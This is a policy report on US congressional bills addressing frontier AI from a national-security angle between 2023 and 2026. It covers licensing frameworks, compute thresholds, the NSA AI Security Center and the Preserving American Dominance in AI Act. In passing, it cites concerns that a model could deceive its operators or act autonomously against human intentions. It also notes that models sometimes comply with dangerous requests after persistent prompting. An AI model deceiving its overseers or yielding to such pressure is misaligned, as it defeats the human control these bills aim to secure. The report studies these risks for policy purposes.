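# National-security bills on frontier AI in the US Congress, 2023–2026, and what became of them

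## How a bill becomes law and what counts as a security framing

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have introduced bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some sponsors use a safety framing, presenting their bills as protection against harm from AI systems in general, including accidents and loss of human control. Others use a security framing, arguing that terrorists might use a model to build a weapon, a foreign government might steal a model, or China might pull ahead. The security framing may do better because Congress passes a large defense law every year, but this is hard to test because a bill's fate also depends on how much it demands and its route through Congress.

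### From introduction to signature

Only a senator or representative can introduce a bill. The bill gets a number, prefixed "H.R." in the House and "S." in the Senate, and goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate usually refers it only to the committee that handles its main subject. Most bills go no further than committee. According to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and each committee's chair decides which ones get attention.

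The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses give their views on the bill, but it doesn't have to. To advance the bill, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. If they vote yes, the bill is "ordered reported". It becomes "reported" only when the committee files it, which can happen later, often with a written report that explains the provisions and estimates their cost.

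A bill reported by a committee goes onto a calendar, a list of bills eligible for the floor, but many never come up. House leaders bring up most of the rest under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but needs a two-thirds vote. For the others, the Rules Committee writes terms specific to each bill, and a simple majority is enough. The process is harder in the Senate, which can take up a bill at once only if no senator objects. Overcoming an objection usually takes 60 votes and several days of floor time, so a single senator can make a minor bill not worth pursuing.

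Both chambers then have to pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise that neither chamber can amend. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override it.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 118th ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Any unfinished bill dies when its Congress ends, even if it was close to passing, and a sponsor who wants to try again must introduce it under a new number and start over. But a bill still pending in early December of an election year can still become law. Of the 274 laws listed in the National Archives' *118th Congress*, 138 were approved on or after 1 December 2024.

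### How rarely bills become law

Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) tabulates bills introduced and laws enacted up to 2022. For the 118th Congress, the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) has the tally for 2023, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) has the tally for 2024. The résumé for 2023 shows 63 public laws in its summary table but lists only 34, so the count of laws below follows the numbers that the National Archives assigns.

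| Congress | Bills and joint resolutions introduced | Public laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 11,416 | 442 | 3.9% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% |

By the same tallies, members of the 118th Congress introduced 16,202 bills, excluding joint resolutions. Committees in the bill's own chamber reported 1,378 of them (8.5%), and that chamber passed 935 (5.8%). Since most bills never leave committee, a frontier AI bill's failure to do so is by itself weak evidence against its sponsors' argument for it. A bill that is reported has got further than most.

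These percentages understate how often proposals succeed, because sponsors often introduce the same proposal in both chambers and only one of the pair can become law. They also count bills that are easy to pass. Of the fifteen laws the president approved on 2 January 2025, twelve named post offices and two named veterans' clinics. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the chances of a bill that puts costs on some of the richest companies in the country.

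The largest distortion in the official success rate comes from leaving out bills that become law inside other bills. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, traced the text of bills into thirty years of enacted laws and found that more bills now pass this way than on their own, which makes the real success rate at least double the official one. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) had already reported a similar pattern for the Senate, where more bills became law as "hitchhikers" on House laws than by themselves.

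### The defense act as a vehicle

The preferred vehicle for these bills is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorizes military programs, while separate laws provide the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts 64 consecutive fiscal years with an enacted defense authorization, and Congress added a 65th in December 2025. Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, treats this record as a striking exception because Congress has moved away from authorizing most other spending in advance.

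This record makes the NDAA a must-pass vehicle, meaning a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass and to which members attach other proposals. The Constitution doesn't require Congress to pass it, but it tends to contain things few members want to vote against, such as the 3.8% military pay raise that Marketplace's *The defense bill includes more than just defense spending* (2025) reported in that year's version. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) found House amendments on crack cocaine, rabies, free tampons and the Grand Canyon in an earlier version, and attributed the practice to the bill's size and near-certain enactment. The act for fiscal year 2025 was one of 240 laws from the 2024 session and filled 794 of their 3,236 pages.

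The House and Senate Armed Services Committees can write a proposal into their drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), members can add it on the floor, and negotiators can put it into the final text. If the subject belongs to another House committee, that committee can agree in writing to waive its review, and the Armed Services Committee prints the letters in its report. Congress also often includes the intelligence authorization act, the annual law for the intelligence agencies, in the NDAA. Each chamber's final vote is on the whole package, so a senator who opposes one AI section can reject it only by voting against everything else in the bill, including the military pay raise.

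That protection only starts once a section is in the final text. Before then, a few negotiators can drop it without a recorded vote, even if one chamber has passed it. When they do, their joint explanatory statement notes the omission under "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", according to the Congressional Research Service. The negotiations don't need a formal conference either. The Congressional Record shows no conference report for 2024, and the defense act still became law.

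Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill. This makes it hard to measure how much security arguments help a proposal become law. A proposal about weapons or spies fits a defense bill better than one about accidents, and once included, it shares the bill's high chance of passing. The security framing may have helped persuade legislators, or the proposal may have passed only because it was in the defense bill.

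### A scale of progress

Six labels cover how far a bill got:

1. Introduced: a member has filed it, and nothing further has happened.
2. Hearing: a committee has taken testimony on the bill itself. A general hearing on AI doesn't count.
3. Reported: a committee has voted to send it to the full chamber. This includes bills that are only ordered reported.
4. Passed one chamber: on its own, or as a section of that chamber's NDAA.
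5. Enacted alone.
6. Enacted inside another law, whole or in part.

A bill can skip the hearing, and some skip the committee too. The last two labels are different routes to the same outcome, and neither ranks above the other. The words "in part" need care because negotiators can easily take the mildest section of an AI bill and leave the rest. It would then be wrong to call the whole bill enacted, and the important fact is which part survived. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson said in *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that they had not yet counted partly enacted bills or bills that became law in a later Congress.

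### What the bills regulate

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Many bills do this with a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations in training above which the bill applies. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, used in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to reach it, while 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

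With a threshold based on training computation, a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. But computation measures the effort that went into a model and is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, a later model can reach the same abilities with less computation and fall below the threshold.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons and threats. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model outside the developer's control without having paid to train it.

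### Three security arguments

The misuse argument is the one closest to ordinary AI safety. A capable model could help a terrorist group or a hostile state make a CBRN weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For this concern, it hardly matters which country built the model. A natural remedy is to require American developers to test for dangerous abilities and withhold models that have them.

A different concern is that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a valuable American model. The remedy is better security at the companies, which Congress can require or have an agency advise on. A sponsor can worry about theft and still think the model is harmless in American hands.

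Another security framing is competition with China, which aims to keep the United States ahead. It leads to limits on what China can buy from American firms and on Chinese products in American systems. It can also lead to fewer rules at home, since testing and licensing take time. Kraus describes a Pentagon AI strategy that puts the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfectly aligned systems. Two members can therefore both invoke national security and vote opposite ways on the same testing requirement, and a tally of "security bills" that ignores this will count bills with opposing aims together.

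### Three kinds of request

How much a bill requires is separate from how its sponsors argue for it. The most demanding kind of provision is a binding duty, which is a legal requirement on private AI developers backed by penalties or by a power to stop deployment. An example would be a requirement to test a model before release or face a fine.

A capacity provision tells a government body to study, test, advise or plan, and puts no duty on developers. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 has several. Examples in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) include Section 1533, which directs the Defense Department to set up a team to assess the AI models it develops and buys, and Section 1535, which creates a steering committee on the department's strategy for advanced AI. Section 6601, on National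 Security Agency guidance against theft and sabotage of AI, is also a capacity provision.

The remaining kind restricts foreign buyers or products. Section 1532 of the same act bars the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Export limits on AI chips also belong to this group, as do the act's rules on American investment in Chinese AI. These restrictions can be strict, and the investment rules bind private Americans, but they differ from regulation of the companies that build frontier models because they concern dealings with a foreign country.

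Some provisions fall between the groups. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for AI, and Kraus notes that these will become terms of the department's relevant procurement contracts. A developer can avoid them by not selling to the department, so they amount to a condition of sale rather than a binding duty.

Comparing a security-framed study with a safety-framed licensing rule would show very little about framing, because a study costs the industry nothing and a licensing rule might cost it a great deal. The useful comparisons are between proposals that ask for similar things and use similar legislative vehicles.

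### Bills that use both framings

Many sponsors argue for a bill on several grounds. We classify such a bill by its title, its findings (the opening statements of fact that justify it), its operative scope (the harms that its duties and powers cover), and what its sponsors said when they introduced or defended it. The bill takes the framing that most of these four support. If they divide evenly, it counts as mixed.

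A bill's title might name foreign adversaries and its findings describe bioweapons, while its operative sections make developers test for loss of human control. The title and findings point to security, but the scope points to safety. Such a bill counts as security-framed if its sponsors talk mainly about terrorists, and as mixed if they talk mainly about runaway systems. If a bill has no findings, as is common for a short section of the NDAA, its title, scope and sponsors' statements determine the classification.

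The security label records how people argued for a bill, which may not be why they wanted it. A sponsor worried about loss of control may talk about China to win votes. Outside observers' labels are not much more reliable. Kraus counts the guidance against AI theft among the defense act's "safety-related provisions", although the guidance's stated target is nation-state adversaries. Such a measure belongs with the security bills, judging by title, scope and sponsors' statements.

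## 2023–2024: the first proposals to oversee frontier models

The security argument for regulating frontier models began as one part of a much wider debate about AI. In September 2023 two senators proposed licensing developers to protect privacy, civil rights, children, elections and national security. By April 2024 four other senators had proposed a license meant only to stop models from helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

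### A license against many kinds of harm

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. They announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, includes the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The framework would require companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

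The framework would also have let people sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, would not have shielded AI companies.

The framework's national security section called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. The proposed license had little to do with national security, and the senators did not name weapons among the things developers would have to test for. The framework's scope and its sponsors' statements suggest that it was framed mainly as a safety measure.

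At a hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing law was enough that cars and medical devices had still needed their own rules after airlines and drugs were regulated. The transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), also shows that two large companies took different positions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, and wanted an emergency brake on any AI that controls infrastructure such as the electrical grid.

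William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted that high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. He also said that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development, so rules would not work without international cooperation. That objection applies at least as strongly to security proposals, since a terrorist can use a foreign model. Microsoft's support is weak evidence that the industry would have accepted licensing, because a company of that size can absorb costs that might stop a start-up.

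Senator Richard Blumenthal hoped to present legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal. A framework has no bill number and no committee can mark it up, so this one falls below the first label on the scale of progress. In September 2025, the two senators instead proposed a testing bill covering national security, public safety and civil liberties, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

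### The hearing on advanced technology

Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, had made a narrower argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee. To keep advanced AI from bad actors, he wanted export controls on chips. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs.

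On 19 September 2023 a Homeland Security subcommittee took up the same concern. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired it, and Mitt Romney of Utah was its senior Republican. Hassan said in her opening statement (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023) that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's risks to the public but less to catastrophic ones, such as AI that helps terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Later security bills would make the same distinction.

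Hassan herself also worried about AI that behaved in unexpected ways, and she wanted research towards hardware that would run only safe systems. Dewey Murdick, the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told her he knew of no clear way to build such controls.

The most detailed plan came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked at the National Security Council. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) called for oversight of AI hardware, training and release. Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report them to the government. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect those models from theft. Independent assessors would examine the models before and during training, and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration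 reviews rocket launches. A developer might have to hold back an unsafe model until it fixed the problem.

He argued that new law was needed to fill a gap in legal authority. He told Romney that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, since the Department of Transportation was already responsible for self-driving cars and the Department of Health and Human Services for medical AI. But he said no part of government had clear authority over a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. This claim is much narrower than saying AI in general needs a regulator, and someone who thinks such a model is unlikely can still accept it.

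There was less evidence that models were dangerous. In his opening statement, Alstott said that existing AI could assist biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When Hassan asked about this risk, Alstott said researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND was comparing how fast teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but he couldn't discuss interim results.

Murdick doubted that chatbots made much difference, since the information was already very easy to get. He thought other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott also wanted screening, for synthesized fragments above a set length, such as 50 base pairs. They disagreed mainly about how much of the biological danger came from AI models.

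Romney said the testimony had only deepened his fears, and that he had understood perhaps half of the recommendations. He thought it unrealistic to expect senators to draft technical safeguards. He said a chief executive would first put someone in charge, then have that person hire experts on each threat.

### The framework of April 2024

Seven months later, Romney put forward his own proposal with Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas and independent Angus King of Maine. They sent it in a letter on 16 April to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and the three other senators in the chamber's AI working group (U.S. Senate, 2024). The letter cites the Homeland Security hearing, Alstott's testimony that the government might lack the authority to act, and warnings from the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies.

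The framework covered the risk of AI being used to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged disinformation, fraud, bias, loss of privacy, election interference and effects on jobs, but left them to other proposals. They omitted radiological weapons, although their letter describes a test in which a language model produced instructions for a dirty bomb. In December 2024, the group and Senator Maggie Hassan built on the framework with the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. That bill did include radiological weapons, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office.

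The framework's more serious omission was loss of human control. A developer would have needed a license to release a frontier model, but the evaluation would have considered only the safeguards against the four risks, so a model that deceived its operators could have passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, raised this problem in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It praised the senators for addressing extreme risks and asked them to cover autonomous systems that might cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. The framework directed the oversight body to study new risks and report them to Congress, but the body could not have refused a license because of them.

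The framework set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and would cover models above it only if they were general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the number from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models of that size. Alstott had suggested the same number six weeks before the order. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, the framework covered only models that did not yet exist, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had given GPT-4 as an example of a model they meant to license.

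The duties followed the three stages in Alstott's testimony:

| Stage | Who must act | Proposed duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI | Report large purchases or heavy use; know and vet customers, especially foreign ones |
| Development | Frontier developers | Notify the oversight body before training; build in safeguards against the four risks; meet cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft |
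| Deployment | Frontier developers | Pass an evaluation and obtain a license before release |

Licenses would have been tiered by risk. A developer could have released a low-risk model as open source, for anyone to download and run, but might have had to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers are consistent with Alstott's warning in testimony that nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it in full.

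The senators did not settle who would issue the licenses. They offered four options:

- A new interagency body, modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.
- The Commerce Department, through its standards institute and its export-control bureau.
- The Energy Department, which has the national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
- A new agency.

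Alstott had also suggested the Department of Homeland Security, but Romney had wondered at the hearing whether it already had too much to do.

The framework focused on security, both in its scope and in its sponsors' statements. Romney talked about stopping foreign adversaries and other bad actors from misusing AI, and Moran about keeping a competitive edge over adversaries. Its list of risks was narrower, but it would still have required frontier developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model, which is about as strong a binding duty as Congress could impose. The four senators' requirement was as strong as the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, but it would have applied to far fewer companies.

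Senate leaders didn't take up the proposal. The working group's report of May 2024 largely avoided extreme risks, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), and Romney complained that the country still had no rules against such risks. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the group also left most of the drafting to the committees. This put the proposal at a disadvantage because it didn't settle on a regulator and so had no obvious committee to adopt it.

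### Two bills in the Commerce Committee

The Senate Commerce Committee already had two AI bills. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. It classified AI systems by how they were used and had no compute threshold.

Under the bill as introduced, companies using "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, would have had to report to the Commerce Department on how they designed and tested them. "Critical-impact" systems, in areas such as infrastructure and criminal justice, would have needed risk assessments, and companies would have certified for themselves that these systems met federal standards. The department could have fined companies that broke the rules. These duties were binding but mostly depended on how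 AI was used, so a frontier model would not have come under the strictest rules just because it could help design a pathogen.

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S.4178) would have required much less of companies. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the same week as the Romney group's letter. The Commerce Department had already set up the AI Safety Institute under its existing powers. The bill would have written the institute into law and had it develop voluntary standards and tests. It also provided for test facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions, and work with allied countries on common standards. Almost all of its provisions were meant to build capacity, and its sponsors argued mainly that it would support innovation and American leadership.

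On 31 July 2024, the committee ordered both bills reported to the full Senate, after replacing the whole text of S.4178 through an amendment in the nature of a substitute. LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the committee's vote to report the bill as the last action. The full Senate voted on neither bill, and both died when the Congress ended in January 2025. A version of the Thune–Klobuchar bill returned in 2026.

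The committee acted five months before the Congress ended, and late passage was common, so lack of time can't fully explain why the bills failed. Companies could object to the penalties in the Thune–Klobuchar bill, but S.4178 had bipartisan sponsors and put almost no burden on industry, so its demands are a poor explanation for its failure. S.4178 didn't pass the Senate by unanimous consent or become part of a larger law, and its legislative history doesn't show whether its subject was the reason.

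### Biosecurity and the Energy Department

In July 2023, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two modest bills on AI and biological threats. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help people develop new pathogens or biological weapons. Such an assessment would have addressed the question on which Alstott and Murdick disagreed. The other bill would have required the department to prepare a strategy for public health threats from AI. Both were capacity provisions, and neither became law.

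Joe Manchin, the West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate Energy Committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a far larger proposal, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, on 10 July 2024. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The department would have used the money to collect scientific data, build computing systems and develop its own AI models for science, energy and national security. At least eight research centers at the national laboratories would each have received at least $30 million a year, and the department would have hired and trained at least 500 researchers.

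Part of the money was for a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. The bill listed seven abilities that the department would have to study at a minimum. Four of them fit the security argument closely:

- revealing classified information;
- helping with nuclear weapons information;
- helping to create CBRN threats and dangers to infrastructure;
- helping to write malware that endangers national security.

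The fifth was the ability to undermine public trust in AI or in national security. The last two were the abilities to deceive a human operator and to act autonomously against human intentions. The bill defined "alignment", the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its findings dealt with nuclear weapons, supercomputers and the national laboratories, but the bill also covered loss of control, which the Romney group had left out of its framework.

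The different treatment may stem from how each proposal would have used its list of risks. Under the April framework, every listed risk was a reason to refuse a company permission to release a model, whereas the Energy Department bill made each one a subject for government research. A sponsor can easily add loss of control to a research program, even if colleagues doubt the danger. The bill's framing is mixed because it covers such a range of risks.

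It did not become law either, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) now lists it as defunct. It had advantages over the April framework, since a committee chair sponsored it and it did not require developers to be licensed. But it would have authorized $12 billion in spending, and its provisions on federal permits, grid connections and data centers' power needs could each have attracted objections. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how Congress responds to a security argument for a simple study.

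### The NSA's AI Security Center

One small security provision did pass. Section 6504 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 required the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems, to have an AI Security Center. The agency had announced such a center in September 2023, so the section mainly gave an existing office a basis in law, and it put no new duties on private developers. The center's work includes writing guidance on defending AI systems against attack and advising national security agencies and defense contractors on using AI securely.

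The idea quickly became law. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had proposed a center of this kind in their Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of May 2024. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the intelligence authorization act. Congress included the final version of that act in the NDAA, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024.

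The proposal for the NSA's center most resembles S.4178, which covered the AI Safety Institute. Both were meant to put an existing government AI office into statute, and neither would have imposed binding duties on frontier developers. Congress enacted only the NSA proposal. The security framing may have helped, but S.4178 was also broader, covering test facilities, prizes and international work, and only the NSA proposal was included in the defense act.

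## December 2024: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Senator Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S.5616, four days before President Biden signed the defense act that gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law. Romney's bill would have restricted the industry far more than the defense act did, by letting the Commerce Department stop a company from releasing a frontier model. Anyone who knowingly released the model anyway would have risked ten years in prison. The bill died about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

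Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan cosponsored the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which the group based on the April 2024 framework. It counts as a security bill on all four tests for framing. Its title is about American dominance, its findings cite officials who warned that AI could help people develop weapons, and its duties cover only CBRN and cyber risks. Hassan's office announced it as dealing exclusively with national security. The word "safety" appears mainly in the name of the proposed office and the title of the official who would have run it.

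### Which models the bill covered

A model came under the bill if it met all of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- it was either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
- people in the United States could use it.

Because of its condition about American users, the bill would also have covered foreign developers. A Chinese company that offered a large enough model to Americans would have had the same duties as an American one, although collecting a fine from it would have been much harder.

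The same condition, that a model be "accessible to users in the United States", does not obviously cover unreleased models, yet the bill's main purpose was to examine models before release. The Commerce Department could have specified in its regulations that the term covers models a developer intends to offer to Americans. Otherwise, a company could have argued that the training-stage duties did not apply to it yet.

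The bill defined "deploying" a model as releasing it, selling it or giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to it, which included publishing an open-source model. A company that kept a model for its own staff was not deploying it, however capable the model was.

The bill defined developers broadly enough to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model, yet a university laboratory that adapted a downloaded frontier model could have taken on the same duties as the company that built it. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the bill, which stated that new requirements should not keep new entrants out of the industry.

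The sponsors described the covered models as "still yet to be developed". At least some leading models of the time were below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to their developers. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released two months after the bill, was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

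The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model a week after the bill was introduced. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion of the model's weights for each one. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 3% of the bill's threshold. The bill therefore would not have applied to V3, although Americans could download it freely.

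The Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the definition every two years, based on models' CBRN and cyber capabilities. Only Congress could have made those changes, so an outdated threshold would have stayed in force until both chambers passed another law.

### Reporting data centers

The bill also covered large data centers, defined as facilities with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A hundred thousand chips with a maximum of 10^15 each would reach that level. At full capacity, such a facility needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model up to the compute threshold. Real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the same run takes about 29 days.

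A facility a tenth of that size could also train a covered model in about 116 days at full capacity, but the reporting rule would not have required its owner to report it.

The bill also didn't say how precise the operations had to be. AI chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, so an owner could have put the same building above or below the threshold by choosing the precision.

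Owners would have had to report only each facility's location and its owner's name, not what anyone was training there. The bill left out the April framework's requirement to notify the government before training began. Developers would have had to report on their precautions during training, but the first formal notice about a particular model would have come when its developer wanted to release it.

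### Duties on sellers and developers

The bill would have imposed know-your-customer rules, similar to those banks follow, on companies that sold advanced AI chips or rented out computing power over the internet. These companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, internet address and ultimate owner, and where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

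These checks did not apply to American customers, and the bill counted any company organized under American law as American. A foreign government could have set up a company in Delaware and rented computing power through it without triggering the checks. Sellers would have needed to examine such arrangements most closely, since a buyer with something to hide has good reason to use one.

Frontier developers would have had two sets of standards to follow. One was for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something dangerous so that the developer can fix the problem. The new office would have issued these standards within a year of enactment.

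The other set of standards was for protecting model weights and other sensitive information from theft. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, would have written or chosen them together with the NSA and others. The bill set no deadline for this work. Developers would have had to follow the standards. Congress enacted only the other proposal on theft, which provided for voluntary guidance from the NSA's AI Security Center.

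### The office in the Commerce Department

In April the senators had left open who would oversee frontier models. The bill would have given that role to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Secretary would have had 180 days to set up the office, and a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have led it.

The office would have borrowed at least one employee for a year or more from each of eight agencies, including the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration. It could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. The exemption matters because the government competes with AI companies for the same specialists.

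The Romney bill would have authorized $50 million for all of this, compared with $12 billion over five years in Manchin and Murkowski's Energy Department bill. It would have placed heavy requirements on companies at little cost to taxpayers, so objections to government spending would not explain much about why it didn't pass.

### A test that developers run themselves

Within a year of enactment, the office would have designed an evaluation for CBRN and cyber risks. The developer would have run it on its own model and sent in the results. The sponsors called this a "take-home test".

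A test run by the developer keeps the office small and spares the company from handing its most valuable property to the government. But a model often refuses a dangerous request put plainly and complies when the tester is more persistent, so a company that tests without much effort can get a reassuring result. The bill did not include the independent assessors that Alstott had proposed. The office could have demanded any additional materials it considered necessary, which might have included access to the model, but the bill did not say so.

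The evaluation would have measured how much a model raised the danger above "baseline risk", the bill's term for a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to a covered frontier model.

Suppose the office gave a group of volunteers a harmless stand-in for a weapons task, and 10% of them completed it using a search engine and any other tools they could find. If 25% of a similar group completed it with the new model, the model would have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A model that produced alarming text but left the rate at 10% would have added nothing to the baseline.

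This partly answers Murdick's doubt that chatbots made much difference. If he was right, the evaluation would have shown it, and the office would have had little reason to stop a model, so the senators did not have to settle his disagreement with Alstott in advance.

The bill still leaves the office two difficult choices: who the "person" is, and how large an increase is too large, since the bill gave no number. The choice of person matters because a model adds little for a trained virologist, who can already do much of the work, but can add more for a beginner. The same model could therefore pass a test with virologists and fail one with beginners.

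Because the baseline assumes no access to any covered frontier model, a developer couldn't have defended a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor had already released a similar one. But models below the threshold did count towards the baseline, so as they improved, the baseline would have risen and a large model would have had to be more dangerous to exceed it. A free model like DeepSeek's could have made American frontier models look safer without reducing the actual risk.

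### Review, prohibition and appeal

A developer would have submitted its results with a written notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could then have chosen to review the results, judging them by standard criteria and deciding whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. If the developer hadn't, the under secretary could have prohibited the release, with an explanation to the developer.

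The company could have asked for another review, which the office would have had to carry out and give priority. It could also have appealed to the Commerce Secretary. The following schedule assumes that it did both and that officials used all the time the bill allowed:

| Step | Days allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 | 90 |
| Notice of the result | 5 | 95 |
| Second review | 90 | 185 |
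| Notice of the result | 5 | 190 |
| Appeal to the Secretary | 90 | 280 |

The total of 280 days, a little over nine months, leaves out the time a company would spend preparing its requests or fixing the model. The first review period also started only when the under secretary accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. But the bill did not require a company to go through the second review before appealing, so a company that appealed at once could have had its answer within 185 days.

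The bill did not expressly require a company to wait during the first review. In effect, it banned the release of a model that the under secretary "has prohibited", and no prohibition existed before a decision. On a literal reading, a company could have run the evaluation, sent in the notice and released the model the next day. This might not matter much for a service that runs on the company's own computers, since the company could switch it off after an adverse decision. But a company that published a model's weights could not get them back. The Secretary had the power to set timelines by regulation and would probably have used it to close this gap.

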